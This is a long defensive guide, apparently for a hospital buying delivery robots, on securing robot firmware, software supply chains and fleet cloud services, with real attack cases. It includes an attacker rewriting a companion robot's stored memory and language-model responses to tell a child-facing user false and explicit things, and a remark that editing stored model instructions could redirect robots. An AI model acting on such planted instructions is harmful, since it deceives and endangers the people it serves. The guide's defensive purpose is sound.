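The count of two active robots fits Unitree's claim that very few were online. The argument about visible files is much weaker, since an owner would have had to look for a program that nobody had mentioned. Even if someone stole the key, theft doesn't explain why the documentation left out the tunnel. Unitree's intent is still unclear, but a hospital doesn't have to settle that question. Unitree's point about who held the key should worry a buyer more than the word "backdoor", because it means a company the owner had never dealt with was responsible for securing access to the robot.

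Either of the hospital's checks might have found the tunnel, but the file inspection was more likely to. SecurityWeek reports that the tunnel program, CloudSail, contacted Unitree's site automatically only if a certain setting was on. With the setting off, a network test might have recorded nothing. The files would still have contained CloudSail and the remains of an older tunnel program that no longer ran.

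### How a robot checks its own firmware

Removing a program like CloudSail achieves little if an attacker can put it back. Secure boot, signed updates and rollback protection together control which software a robot will run.

Secure boot checks each piece of start-up software before running it:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a short program that the chip maker built permanently into the chip.
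2. This program reads the vendor's public key, or a short fingerprint of it, from tiny fuses in the chip. The vendor sets the fuses once, and nobody can reset them.
3. The program uses the key to check the signature on the bootloader, the software that loads the operating system. If the check fails, the robot doesn't start normally.
4. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system can then check the robot's other programs.

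Surve and colleagues list NVIDIA's Jetson computers, which many robots contain, among the hardware that supports secure boot. However, the robot's vendor has to set the fuses, turn the checks on and decide how far they go. If the checks stop at the operating system, an attacker can still replace the program that steers the wheels.

Before installing a signed update, the robot checks the signature and confirms that the update is meant for its model. In a careful design, the robot then writes the new version to a spare area of storage and keeps the old one, so it can return to the old version if the new one fails to start.

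Rollback protection prevents an attacker from installing old firmware with known flaws. An old version still has a valid signature, even if it contains a publicly known flaw that an attacker could exploit. The robot therefore stores a minimum version number in memory that only allows the number to increase, and rejects any firmware below it. The vendor has to raise the minimum after each important fix, or the robot will still accept the flawed versions.

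| Protection | What it stops | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Altered software that someone has written to the robot's storage | An attack on a program that is already running, or any software signed with the vendor's key |
| Signed updates | An update that someone changed on the way or made without the key | A malicious update that the vendor signed without noticing, or one signed with a stolen key |
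| Rollback protection | A return to a genuine version with a known flaw | A malicious version with a higher number, or an attacker who blocks updates so that the robot keeps its current flaws |

The hardware that makes the first check can itself have flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's AI models found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source security chip design, and that its developers have since patched it.

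Vendors sometimes use encryption where they need a signature. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes this mistake in Unitree's updates. The company encrypted its update files, and the robots accepted any correctly formatted file they could decrypt. But the same secret encrypts and decrypts the files, and it was in the robots' update software, so anyone who extracted it could make an update that the robots would accept as Unitree's. The files also contained a checksum, a number that reveals accidental damage, but an attacker can calculate a new one. A signature would have prevented this, because the robots would have held only the public key.

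An attacker could use this flaw to replace the robot's whole operating system, permanently disable the robot or install hidden access that survives later updates. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US standards agency's vulnerability database, the flaw appeared to affect everything Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026. The entry adds that there was no publicly documented way to deliver a false update without the owner's knowledge, so an attacker still needed access to the robot or a second flaw. The products listed are all versions of the Go1 and Go2, so a hospital that searched only for "G1" could miss a flaw that probably affects its humanoid.

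### Testing what the robot refuses

The hospital can't tell from a vendor's statement that the robot "supports secure boot" whether the checks are on. For the fourth check, the team should ask the vendor for a genuine update with a small change made after signing, an update signed with an unrelated key, and a genuine update with a version below the current minimum. The robot should refuse all three and log each attempt.

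The team should repeat the test over every route that can install software, including the network, the USB port and a technician's laptop. A robot may check the updates it downloads but accept any update that arrives by cable. The main computer may also pass firmware to the lidar and the motor controllers without checking its signature. If the vendor won't provide test files, the hospital can ask for an independent laboratory's results on the same model and firmware version.

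A Bluetooth flaw that Makris and Finisterre disclosed in September 2025 shows why these checks matter after an attacker gets in. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that it affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, whose owners use Bluetooth to connect them to Wi-Fi. The robots all accepted the same built-in key, which Makris had already published, and did not check the contents of the setup messages. An attacker within Bluetooth range could gain full control of the onboard computer. Separate keys for each robot and a check on the messages would have stopped the attack.

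Makris warned that an attacker could hide a program in the robot's start-up routine, where it would send out data and block new firmware without the owner noticing. The hospital then could not fix the robot with a security update, the usual remedy. The researchers also warned that an infected robot could find and infect others within Bluetooth range. An infection could spread easily this way among two hundred delivery robots that pass each other in corridors, and a firewall would not stop it because it would never cross the hospital network.

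These were warnings about what the flaw made possible. The published attack, as Makris described it, only restarted a robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) states that the research demonstrated attacks capable of spreading through fleets, which goes further than the published example. Still, full control of a robot via Bluetooth is most of what such an infection needs.

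Secure boot that covers the start-up routine would make it much harder to keep the hidden program in place. The hospital also needs a way, such as a locked recovery mode in the chip, to reinstall a robot's firmware without relying on the software already installed. It should try this on the test robot before needing it. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that owners could meanwhile turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network.

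Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May 2025 and went public after the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported another Bluetooth route to full control of the G1. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that new firmware blocked it on 1 September, although the researcher who found the flaw had not checked the fix.

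Many of these cases involve Unitree partly because its robots are cheap and easy to buy, as Mayoral-Vilches pointed out. The number of published flaws is therefore a poor measure of how Unitree compares with companies whose robots researchers can't afford. One known design difference is that Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot its own cryptographic keys, according to Sabouri, who relied on public documents and did not test the robots.

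### Who holds the keys, and whether anyone can replace them

The fifth check is a set of questions, because no test on the robot can reveal who else could sign its firmware. The hospital should ask the vendor:

- which people and companies can sign firmware for the robot, including the makers of the lidar and the motor controllers;
- whether the private key sits in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key;
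- how many people must approve a signature;
- how the robots would stop trusting a stolen key;
- who would get the key if the vendor closed or another company bought it.

How a vendor can recover from a stolen signing key depends partly on the chip. Some chips have room for spare keys and a fuse that cancels the old one. If the chip holds only one key, the vendor may have to replace the circuit board in every robot. A hardware security module keeps the key from being copied, but an intruder in the vendor's network may still be able to submit a malicious file for signing.

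The algorithm used to sign a robot's firmware may also have to change, because a serious weakness in it could let attackers forge the vendor's signature without stealing the signing key. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name the algorithms, so robot owners can't tell whether their firmware is affected. The companies reported no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer US algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. They both plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

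Newer algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no working product, but a vendor that had built HAWK permanently into its robots would have been unable to replace it. Buyers should therefore ask for a design that allows algorithms to be changed, not just for the newest algorithm.

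A vendor can change the signature algorithm in the update software through an ordinary update, provided it does so while the robots can still trust the old signatures. After that, a forger could send a fake update instead. Nobody can rewrite the program built into the processor. If that program supports only one algorithm, the vendor can still have the update software check a second signature made with a newer one. That would protect downloads, but not a robot whose storage an attacker can overwrite through a USB port. Before buying robots it expects to use for 12 years, a hospital should find out which signature algorithms their processors support.

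### Updating 200 robots in stages

A malicious update signed with the vendor's real key would pass every check described so far. The hospital can still limit how many robots receive it at once. If the hospital first updates 5% of its 200 robots, only 10 are at risk, provided the fault shows before the next stage.

How long to wait depends on how often the fault appears. Suppose a bad update causes a visible fault in one delivery out of 1,000, at random, and each robot makes 20 deliveries a day. The 10 robots make 200 deliveries a day, so the chance of seeing the fault on the first day is 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 18%. The chance rises to about 75% after a week and 94% after two. A hospital that updated the other 190 robots after one day would usually do so without having seen the fault.

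The first 10 robots should do normal work and cover different wards, lifts and production batches. The team should compare their routes, stops and network connections with those of the robots still on the old version, because a malicious update may cause no visible fault.

This calculation doesn't work if the attacker chooses the timing. A malicious update could behave normally for two months and then act on all 200 robots on the same day. Waiting longer helps only if someone discovers the attack in the meantime, perhaps at another hospital or at the vendor. A long wait also leaves 190 robots vulnerable when the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

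The hospital also needs to control the stages itself. If the vendor's update server controls which robots update first, an attacker who takes over that server can update them all at once. Requiring the hospital's approval on each robot before it installs anything would prevent this, as long as the approval doesn't pass through the same server. The vendor should raise the minimum version number only after the last stage. If the first 10 robots raise it as soon as they install the update, rollback protection will stop them from going back to the old version.

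### Sensors and calibration

An attacker can also make a robot behave dangerously without changing its programs, by tampering with the calibration of its sensors. Every sensor has small errors, so the manufacturer calibrates it by comparing it with a more accurate instrument and recording the corrections. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (Shah, 2019) describes calibration as a supply chain of its own. A factory calibrates the sensor against a reference unit, which another laboratory has calibrated against a better one, and so on up to a national measurement institute. If one reference unit is wrong, everything calibrated from it must be recalibrated.

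A robot relies on its stored corrections, so an attacker who can change them gains some control over its movements. Suppose a delivery robot stops when its lidar measures 50 cm to an obstacle. If someone changes the calibration so that every distance reads 20 cm too long, the robot will stop 30 cm away, even though its software is genuine and works as designed.

There is laboratory evidence for the last step of such an attack. Shah describes an experiment in which Quarta and colleagues changed the calibration values in an industrial robot's controller. This made a motor move erratically because the controller was correcting for an error that differed from the real one. The researchers altered the values directly in the controller, not through a calibration laboratory or a sensor factory. *ViSTR-GP* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks on automated robots, also lists tampering with calibration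 in firmware as a way to exploit sensors.

No real-world attack on a robot through its calibration supply chain appears to have been documented. This is only weak reassurance, because an investigator could easily mistake a sabotaged sensor for a worn or badly fitted one. For now, the hospital has more reason to spend its time on firmware and remote access, where researchers have demonstrated working attacks on commercial robots.

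Signatures help less with calibration data than with firmware. Every robot of one model can run the same signed software, but each sensor has its own calibration corrections, which the vendor may store separately and leave unsigned. Shah suggests checking calibration during secure boot and refusing to start the robot if the calibration is invalid. A signed calibration record for each sensor would make this possible, but the check would not detect errors the factory made when measuring the sensor and then signed.

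Measurements during use can catch that. *Secure Calibration for Safety-Critical IoT* (2019) argues for checking calibration continually while a device is working. The hospital could put markers at measured distances beside the charging stations and have each robot compare its lidar reading with the known distance every time it docks. Someone should measure those distances with a tape rather than another robot, because two lidars from the same factory may have the same error.

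## Controlling third-party robot software packages

A signed update usually includes packages written by people outside the vendor's company. A package is a bundle of software that a computer can install in one step. The robots will accept whatever the vendor signs, so the vendor has to check these packages before signing the update, and the hospital has to find out how the vendor checks them.

### Four routes onto the robot

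ROS 2 software usually reaches a robot by one of four routes, and the same robot may use them all.

| Route | How the software gets to the robot | How an attacker could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Package repository | Build servers turn the maintainers' source code into packages that are ready to install. The robot's computer downloads them and checks the repository's signature | Take over a build server, or persuade a developer to add another repository |
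| Source code | A developer copies code from a site such as GitHub and builds it | Hijack a maintainer's account and change the code, or offer an altered copy under a similar name |
| Container image | A developer downloads one large file that holds a program and everything it needs to run | Publish a poisoned image, or put one behind a familiar label |
| Python package | A developer installs a package from PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software, and the installer fetches any others it needs | Register a lookalike name, or steal a maintainer's login and publish a new version |

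These attacks differ in reach. A lookalike package name affects only developers who mistype or misremember the real one, whereas someone who hijacks a maintainer's account can reach everyone who installs the next version. An attacker who controls a build server can add malicious code to every package built there. This doesn't change the maintainers' published source code, so the malicious code can't be found by reading it.

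ROS itself appears to have had a break-in of this kind. According to *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (Sakib, Martinez and colleagues, 2025), Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, reported a compromise of its official build servers in 2019. The attacker used a flaw in Jenkins, a program that automates builds, and Open Robotics replaced the key that signed ROS packages. This brief second-hand account doesn't cover whether the attacker altered any packages or copied the old key, so it is worth checking Open Robotics' own notice before relying on the case.

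Replacing a signing key also takes work on every computer that trusts it. A robot whose owner never removed the old key would still accept packages signed with it.

### How much ROS software comes from unofficial sources

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng et al., 2026) collected usage figures for 4,429 ROS-related container images and 5,322 code repositories. The main verified publishers, including the ROS project, accounted for 89.8% of the 74.7 million image downloads. About 4,400 images from all other publishers accounted for the remaining 7.6 million.

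The code repositories had 3,636 owners, and only 76 of them were official. More than 2,000 repositories had fewer than five stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. Probably few people besides the owners have examined that code.

Shen and colleagues stress that these figures don't show that any of the software is malicious. An unofficial repository might contain a university's navigation program or a sensor maker's driver. Download counts also don't reliably indicate how many robots are exposed, because an automated build may download the same image hundreds of times. The outside images averaged about 1,700 downloads each, although a few popular ones probably account for most of the downloads.

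Still, a robot owner can easily end up with one of these images. For example, a contractor connecting the hospital's robots to its lifts might build on a stranger's image because it already contains the right drivers.

### When the security tool is the compromised part

SROS2 can encrypt the messages between a robot's programs and check which program sent each one, so a motor driver doesn't have to accept steering directions from every program that can publish them. But SROS2 is itself a package that someone has to install, and Sakib and colleagues investigated what happens if it is malicious.

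In the experiment, a Quanser QCar2, a small self-driving research car, followed a route with four stop signs. One program published camera images, another searched them for stop signs, a third calculated the speed and steering, and a fourth controlled the motors. SROS2 protected the messages between the programs.

The attacker in the study was an outside distributor of ROS packages, without physical access to the car or administrator rights on it. The attacker supplied an altered version of the SROS2 tools that looked and worked like the original. When someone used this version to create the car's credentials, it also sent copies to the attacker, including private keys, certificates and the files that define what each program may do. It disguised the copies as the lookups computers use to find each other's addresses.

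Until then, the protection had stopped a second car on the same network, which did not have the stolen files, from seeing any of the protected channels. The attacker's computer could use the files to list and publish on every channel, and the car's programs accepted its messages as genuine.

The researchers then sent false messages more often than the real programs sent true ones. A false command to stop halted the car on a clear road, and a command for full speed caused a crash. False steering values turned it off its route. The researchers could also change how the car drove without sending false control commands. It stopped too early when they reported a stop sign as closer than it was, and failed to stop when they reported a nearby sign as five metres away.

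The attack relied on the developer trusting the distributor and on the car's programs accepting messages from anyone with a valid key. Sakib and colleagues recommend stronger package checks and programs that reject physically implausible messages. A simple range check would probably have missed the false stop sign, though, because five metres is an ordinary distance. To catch it, a program would have to detect that the sign had suddenly moved away, or compare the camera's data with another sensor's.

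The study shows what an attacker can do with stolen keys, but it provides little evidence of how likely the theft is. The attacker already had a computer on the car's private network, and nobody tested whether a developer would install the altered package. Each effect also comes from a single trial.

The earlier *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar, 2019) describes an attack using OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that ROS 2's security features can rely on. The researchers replaced the library with an altered copy that encrypted messages correctly but also saved the keys and the unencrypted text. In one test, two ROS 2 programs exchanged a greeting with security on, and the altered library recorded it in plain text. The researchers also found that the software didn't check whether someone had changed the file specifying where its credentials are,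 so an attacker could substitute their own.

The tests ran on ordinary computers, with no moving robot. An attacker would need administrator rights to replace the library, which is a serious obstacle for an outsider. But a malicious package often gets those rights during installation.

Encryption could not have prevented either attack, because the tool that creates the encryption keys has access to them and the library that encrypts a message has to read it first. Shen and colleagues showed on a physical robot arm that protected messages can also carry false data if the software that sends them is compromised.

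Removing the malicious package would not end such an attack, because the stolen keys would still work. The vendor would have to create new keys with clean tools and make every robot reject the old ones.

### Two attacks on LiteLLM

Robots also depend on software unrelated to ROS. LiteLLM, for example, is a Python package that lets a program call hosted models from many companies in the same way. The hospital's vendor might use it in its cloud to send nurses' requests to the hosted language model.

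On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions searched a computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's maintainers suspect that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner used in the project's builds. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. They then uploaded the malicious versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process.

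LiteLLM says the compromised code was online for about 40 minutes, while *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (Snyk, 2026) says about three hours. Snyk, a security company, estimates that LiteLLM has 3.4 million downloads a day. At that rate, there would have been roughly 95,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 425,000 in three hours, although many would have been of older, safe versions. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) reported that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

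LiteLLM's notice doesn't mention robots, so it is unknown whether the attack affected any. LiteLLM's maintainers might not know either, since anyone can download the package without an account. A robot could be at risk even without LiteLLM installed on it. If the hospital's vendor had run a malicious version in its cloud, the attacker could have stolen credentials for the servers that command all 200 robots.

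LiteLLM tightened its release process, but another attacker got through it in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this attack to May, when the company mistakenly published a file containing a master key for an internal tool. LiteLLM removed the file but forgot to cancel the key. The attacker used the key to gain owner-level access to the project's code and then stole access tokens, which work like passwords, from two engineers.

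A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's access could have removed the rule anyway.

LiteLLM's own systems then built, signed and published the malicious version. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

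### Fewer packages, fixed versions and a private mirror

The simplest control is to install fewer packages. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of a package for calling Mistral AI's models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacted Mistral's service directly and never used the package. A robot vendor that calls only one hosted model could likewise do without LiteLLM, and would then have avoided both LiteLLM attacks. However, it would have to write and maintain its own connection code.

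Every vendor needs an encryption library, but the tools that create keys don't have to be on the robot. In the QCar2 study, the altered tool sent the keys out over the network as it created them. Creating the keys on a computer with no network connection would have blocked that.

The vendor should pin each remaining package to the exact version the vendor tested, so that a build doesn't use the newest one instead. The vendor should also record each file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short value calculated from the file's contents. If someone changes the file later, the fingerprint no longer matches and the build stops.

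The March attack did not affect the official LiteLLM container image because its build used fixed package versions. However, JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* describes how the project installed the newest version of the Trivy scanner each time, without checking its fingerprint. Pinning an earlier version would have kept the malicious Trivy release out of the build.

The vendor's list also has to cover packages that other packages depend on. The LiteLLM team warned that some projects could have installed a malicious version of LiteLLM this way without listing it as a direct dependency.

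Container labels are also unreliable, because the publisher can move a label from one image to another. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" both led to poisoned images during the October attack. A vendor that followed "main-stable" in the hope of getting a well-tested version would have received the malware. Pinning an earlier image by its fingerprint would have prevented this.

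Checking against a fingerprint of the official SROS2 package would also have exposed the altered one in the QCar2 study. But pinning doesn't help if the vendor pins a malicious package. It also keeps old flaws in place, so someone has to review the pinned versions regularly and move to newer ones.

The next control is a private mirror, a server with the vendor's own copies of approved packages. If robots and build computers can download only from the mirror, a developer who mistypes a name gets an error instead of a lookalike package. The vendor can also hold back new versions for a few days. A one-day delay would have avoided both the March and October attacks. Even by Snyk's estimate, the malicious LiteLLM versions were on PyPI for only about three hours in March, and in October PyPI blocked the malicious versions in under two hours.

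This wait has the same weakness as a staged update. The altered SROS2 tools behaved normally for anyone who used them, so they might have gone unnoticed for months. The vendor also needs a faster way to approve urgent security fixes.

### Signatures, build records and independent rebuilds

A package's signature shows whose key signed it. A separately signed provenance record describes how the package was made, including its source code and build system. The vendor can reject any package whose record is missing or names the wrong build system. In March, the attacker uploaded the malicious LiteLLM versions outside the project's normal release process. Checking for a genuine provenance record would probably have blocked them if LiteLLM had published such records and the vendor had required them.

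The October version would have passed a signature check, since LiteLLM's own systems had signed it. A build record might still have revealed the attack, because the attacker had redirected the release process to a different code repository. But the vendor would have had to check the repository's name in the record, and an attacker with that much control might have been able to falsify it.

In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, in which the build system normally gets a short-lived certificate for each release. This leaves no permanent key to steal. Keyless signing would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker could use LiteLLM's release process without stealing the signing key.

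Signature checks also depend on which keys a computer trusts. The altered SROS2 package would have failed a check against the official ROS key. However, a developer who adds another distributor's repository usually also adds its key, and the package would then pass.

A signature check during installation would also have missed the altered OpenSSL library if an attacker had swapped it in afterwards. To detect such changes, DiLuoffo and colleagues recommend a Linux feature that compares files with recorded fingerprints before programs use them, and a security chip that protects the records. This works only if the fingerprints come from a clean system. If a vendor had recorded them after installing the altered SROS2 tools, the robot would have accepted those tools as correct.

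Reproducible builds allow a more independent check. A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code and build tools gets exactly the same file. Someone outside the project can then rebuild a package and compare it with the published one. This would be a good defence against a compromised build server like the one reported at Open Robotics, as long as the rebuild ran on separate computers.

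Rebuilding the package from its official source code and comparing it with the published version could also have exposed both LiteLLM attacks. The public source code was clean in March, so a rebuilt package would have differed from the malicious versions. The October version came from the attacker's repository, so a rebuild from the official repository should have differed too. After the March attack, LiteLLM did a similar comparison and confirmed that its earlier releases matched their source code.

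In the QCar2 study, rebuilding SROS2 from its official source and comparing the two copies would have revealed the changes. This comparison can't detect malicious code that is already in the official source, because both copies will contain it. Many packages also differ between builds for harmless reasons, such as a date stored in the file. A vendor with limited time could start with the packages that handle keys, updates and motor commands.

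### Matching the SBOM to new warnings

Some malicious packages will get past these checks, and the vendor then has to find every affected computer quickly. A program can do this by checking the component names and versions in an SBOM against each new advisory, a public warning that lists the affected versions.

An advisory comes too late to prevent the first thefts. The security mailing list post *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026) relayed the advisory about the March attack on 25 March, the day after the malicious versions had disappeared from PyPI. By matching the advisory against its SBOMs, the vendor could still have identified which computers had contained the malware and therefore which credentials to replace. It would need a dated SBOM for every build, because a computer that had since moved to a safe version would no longer match.

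Martin reports that the October attacker was trying out stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. A vendor that checked for new advisories weekly would have been far too slow, and even one that checked daily might not have looked until after the attacker had started.

An SBOM also has gaps. Trivy was a build tool, not part of LiteLLM, so an SBOM for LiteLLM would not normally have listed it. The hospital should ask its vendor to keep a list of build tools as well. The altered SROS2 and OpenSSL files could have had the same names and versions as the originals, so an SBOM without file fingerprints would not have revealed the changes. If the vendor includes fingerprints, the hospital can compare them with those of the files on its test robot.

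If the vendor sends a new SBOM with each update, the hospital can check it against security advisories itself. The hospital should also ask for an SBOM for the vendor's cloud, where a package like LiteLLM is most likely to be.

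## Securing the cloud services that command a fleet

A vendor's cloud can deliver a command from someone who has no right to give it, even if every package in the cloud is genuine. In 2026, researchers found that DJI's, Shark's and Unitree's servers checked that a caller's credentials were valid, but not that the caller owned the robot. As a result, the owner of one DJI or Shark vacuum cleaner could reach strangers' vacuums, and any Unitree customer could get the secret keys to other customers' humanoids.

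### How a command passes through the broker

A message broker sorts messages into channels, which the MQTT protocol calls topics. Suppose each of the hospital's robots has one channel for commands and another for status reports. When robot 117 starts up, it connects to the broker and subscribes to its command channel. When a nurse asks for antibiotics, the vendor's dispatch program publishes an order on that channel sending the robot to the pharmacy. The broker forwards the order to every client subscribed to the channel, which should be only robot 117. The robot publishes its position and battery level on its status channel, where the dispatch program reads them.

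The broker should authenticate each client when it connects, for example by checking its certificate. Each time the client subscribes or publishes to a channel, the broker should also check whether that client is allowed to use it. If the vendor never set such permissions, the broker may let any connected client use every channel. A client can subscribe to many channels at once with a wildcard, a pattern that matches all their names. The dispatch program needs a wildcard to follow the whole fleet, but the robots don't need one.

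Some requests, such as downloading a map or pairing a new phone, go to the vendor's web servers and never pass through the broker. Each request identifies a robot, usually by serial number, and the server should check that the robot belongs to the caller's account. Without that check, a caller can get data from another customer's robot by entering its serial number.

### Four fleets open to outsiders

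The DJI case became public in February. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, then wrote his own control app. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reports that about 7,000 vacuums responded to the app.

According to DroneXL (2026), Azdoufal logged in with the token from his own vacuum, but DJI's broker had no permissions for individual channels. Fortune (2026) reports that he could have watched live video, listened through microphones and collected floor plans from homes in 24 countries. He told The Verge that he tried the remote control and camera with a friend. The figure of 7,000 is therefore the number of vacuums that responded to his app, not the number he drove.

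In its first response, DJI stressed that it had always encrypted the traffic. Azdoufal replied that encryption "only protects the pipe, not what's inside the pipe", as quoted by Secure IoT House. He was right, because the broker decrypts each message for whoever has subscribed to it, and Azdoufal was a logged-in customer. DJI patched the flaw within weeks and later paid him $30,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*.

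The Shark flaw, published in July, affected far more robots. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 took apart a vacuum and copied the certificate it used to log in to Amazon's broker. The manufacturer, SharkNinja, had never restricted the certificate to that vacuum, so it worked for any Shark vacuum in the same cloud region (a separate group of Amazon data centres). A program on the vacuums also ran text from their cloud records as system commands with full rights. Anyone with a certificate could therefore steer another vacuum and take over its whole computer.

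According to Tom's Hardware, roughly 674,000 vacuums replied to a test message from tokay0, or 44% of those he saw in a day. He tested control on only two vacuums, both his own. The attack worked from one model to another, so many of the others were probably vulnerable, but a reply doesn't prove that a vacuum would have carried out a command. The count covers one region on one day, so it may understate how many vacuums the flaw affected across Shark's whole fleet.

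SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July by changing its own cloud settings, so owners didn't have to install anything. The fix came 20 weeks after tokay0 first reported the flaw on 1 March and, according to CyberInsider, a week after he published his findings on 13 July. Before the fix, owners who knew about the flaw could only have taken their vacuums offline, because they had no way to fix it themselves.

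Olivier Laflamme found that Unitree's web service for recovering a robot's secret key would give the key for a G1 EDU, a version of the G1 humanoid, to anyone logged in to a Unitree account. With the key, a nearby attacker could get past the robot's Bluetooth protection and exploit a flaw in its Wi-Fi setup to take over the computer that controls its movement. Laflamme published the attack in August under the name UniBLEed.

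The service could have given out keys for robots anywhere, but an attacker had to be within Bluetooth range to use them in this attack. Unitree had added the ownership check in July, before Laflamme published, but The Hacker News notes that the cloud-assisted route still worked for someone who already had the key. An ownership check stops new leaks, but the vendor also has to replace any keys that may already have leaked.

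Unitree's cloud management services had an earlier serious flaw. The programme of CCC, a German hackers' association, lists a December 2025 talk by Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao, who used that flaw to take over "any Unitree G1 robot connected to the Internet". The attack needed no Bluetooth connection to the target, so its potential reach was much greater than UniBLEed's.

The October case involved speech and private data, not movement. Energize Lab makes Eiliko, a small companion robot that uses a large language model to talk with children and adults. Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the company's whole active fleet of 68,000 robots, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Verge. The data included more than 31,000 children's profiles.

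A Verge reporter tested this by buying an Eiliko and talking to it for ten minutes. Azdoufal had a full transcript within minutes. He then remotely changed the robot's stored memory and its model's responses, and it falsely told the reporter that their parents had died in a car crash. In a later test it gave sexually explicit orders. Some safeguards still worked, such as a warning against getting into a stranger's car. Azdoufal said an attacker could change every robot in the fleet at once, but the demonstration involved only the reporter's robot.

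An attacker could change a delivery robot's plans by editing the instructions that the vendor's cloud stores for the hosted language model.

| Robots | What the server checked | What was missing | Robots within reach | What the researcher demonstrated | Where the company fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | A valid token from one vacuum | Permissions for each channel | About 7,000 answered | Remote control and live video, tested with a friend | DJI's side, within weeks |
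| Shark vacuums | A valid certificate from one vacuum | A limit to that vacuum's own channels | 1,517,605 seen in one region, of which 673,816 gave a relevant reply | Full control, on two vacuums | Shark's cloud settings |
| Unitree G1 EDU | A valid customer account | A check that the account owned the robot | Unknown number of keys, each usable within Bluetooth range | Full control, on two robots | Unitree's cloud, then new firmware |
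| Energize Lab's Eiliko | Unclear | Unclear | About 68,000 | Reading one reporter's conversation and changing what the robot told the reporter | Unclear |

Renting servers from a large company did not prevent these problems. SharkNinja used Amazon's broker, and AiF's *Робот‑игрушка передает данные на незащищенные серверы в КНР* (2026) reports that Energize Lab's profiles were on Alibaba Cloud. Amazon's service can restrict each certificate to one device, but SharkNinja had to write that restriction itself. If a vendor answers the hospital's security questions with "we run on Amazon", the hospital should ask to see the permissions attached to its robots' certificates.

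### How much skill an attacker needs

Azdoufal used a general-purpose coding assistant. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026), a study published in March, tested CAI, an AI agent built to find security flaws. The researchers gave CAI the names of three consumer robots and no technical documents. The robots were a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell exoskeleton (motorised supports that help the wearer walk) and a HOBOT window cleaner.

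CAI looked for the robots' network and wireless connections, searched them for weaknesses and developed working attacks where it could. People guided the work and stepped in for safety when a test extended to a manufacturer's cloud. The tests found 38 flaws, 30 of which the researchers rated high or critical. Four of the findings are weaker than the rest, because two come only from reading the exoskeleton's app code, without a working attack, and two are failures to meet privacy rules.

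The lawnmower's back-end had the worst problems. Every Hookii mower used the same credentials for the broker, and the broker still had its factory-set administrator password. With these, the researchers listed 267 connected mowers and confirmed that they could publish commands to any of them. They don't describe moving a customer's mower. Channel permissions alone would not have solved this, because the broker can't distinguish between mowers that use the same credentials.

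Hypershell's server for its leg exoskeleton gave an owner's email address and usage history to anyone who supplied the device's number, without a login. An attacker could work out that number from the identifier that the exoskeleton broadcasts over Bluetooth. The app's code also indicated that any logged-in user could get the secret for pairing with any exoskeleton, the same mistake Unitree made with the G1's keys.

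HOBOT's window cleaner relies on Gizwits, a cloud platform that serves many manufacturers. The phone app contained HOBOT's credentials for the platform, so anyone who took the app apart could copy them. Login tokens lasted 180 days, and the researchers could create 20 anonymous accounts in ten seconds. Once, a request with HOBOT's credentials returned a description of another company's air conditioner, including the settings its app can change. The researchers couldn't reproduce this. If it was a real leak, customers of one manufacturer could be at risk from a flaw in another's product.

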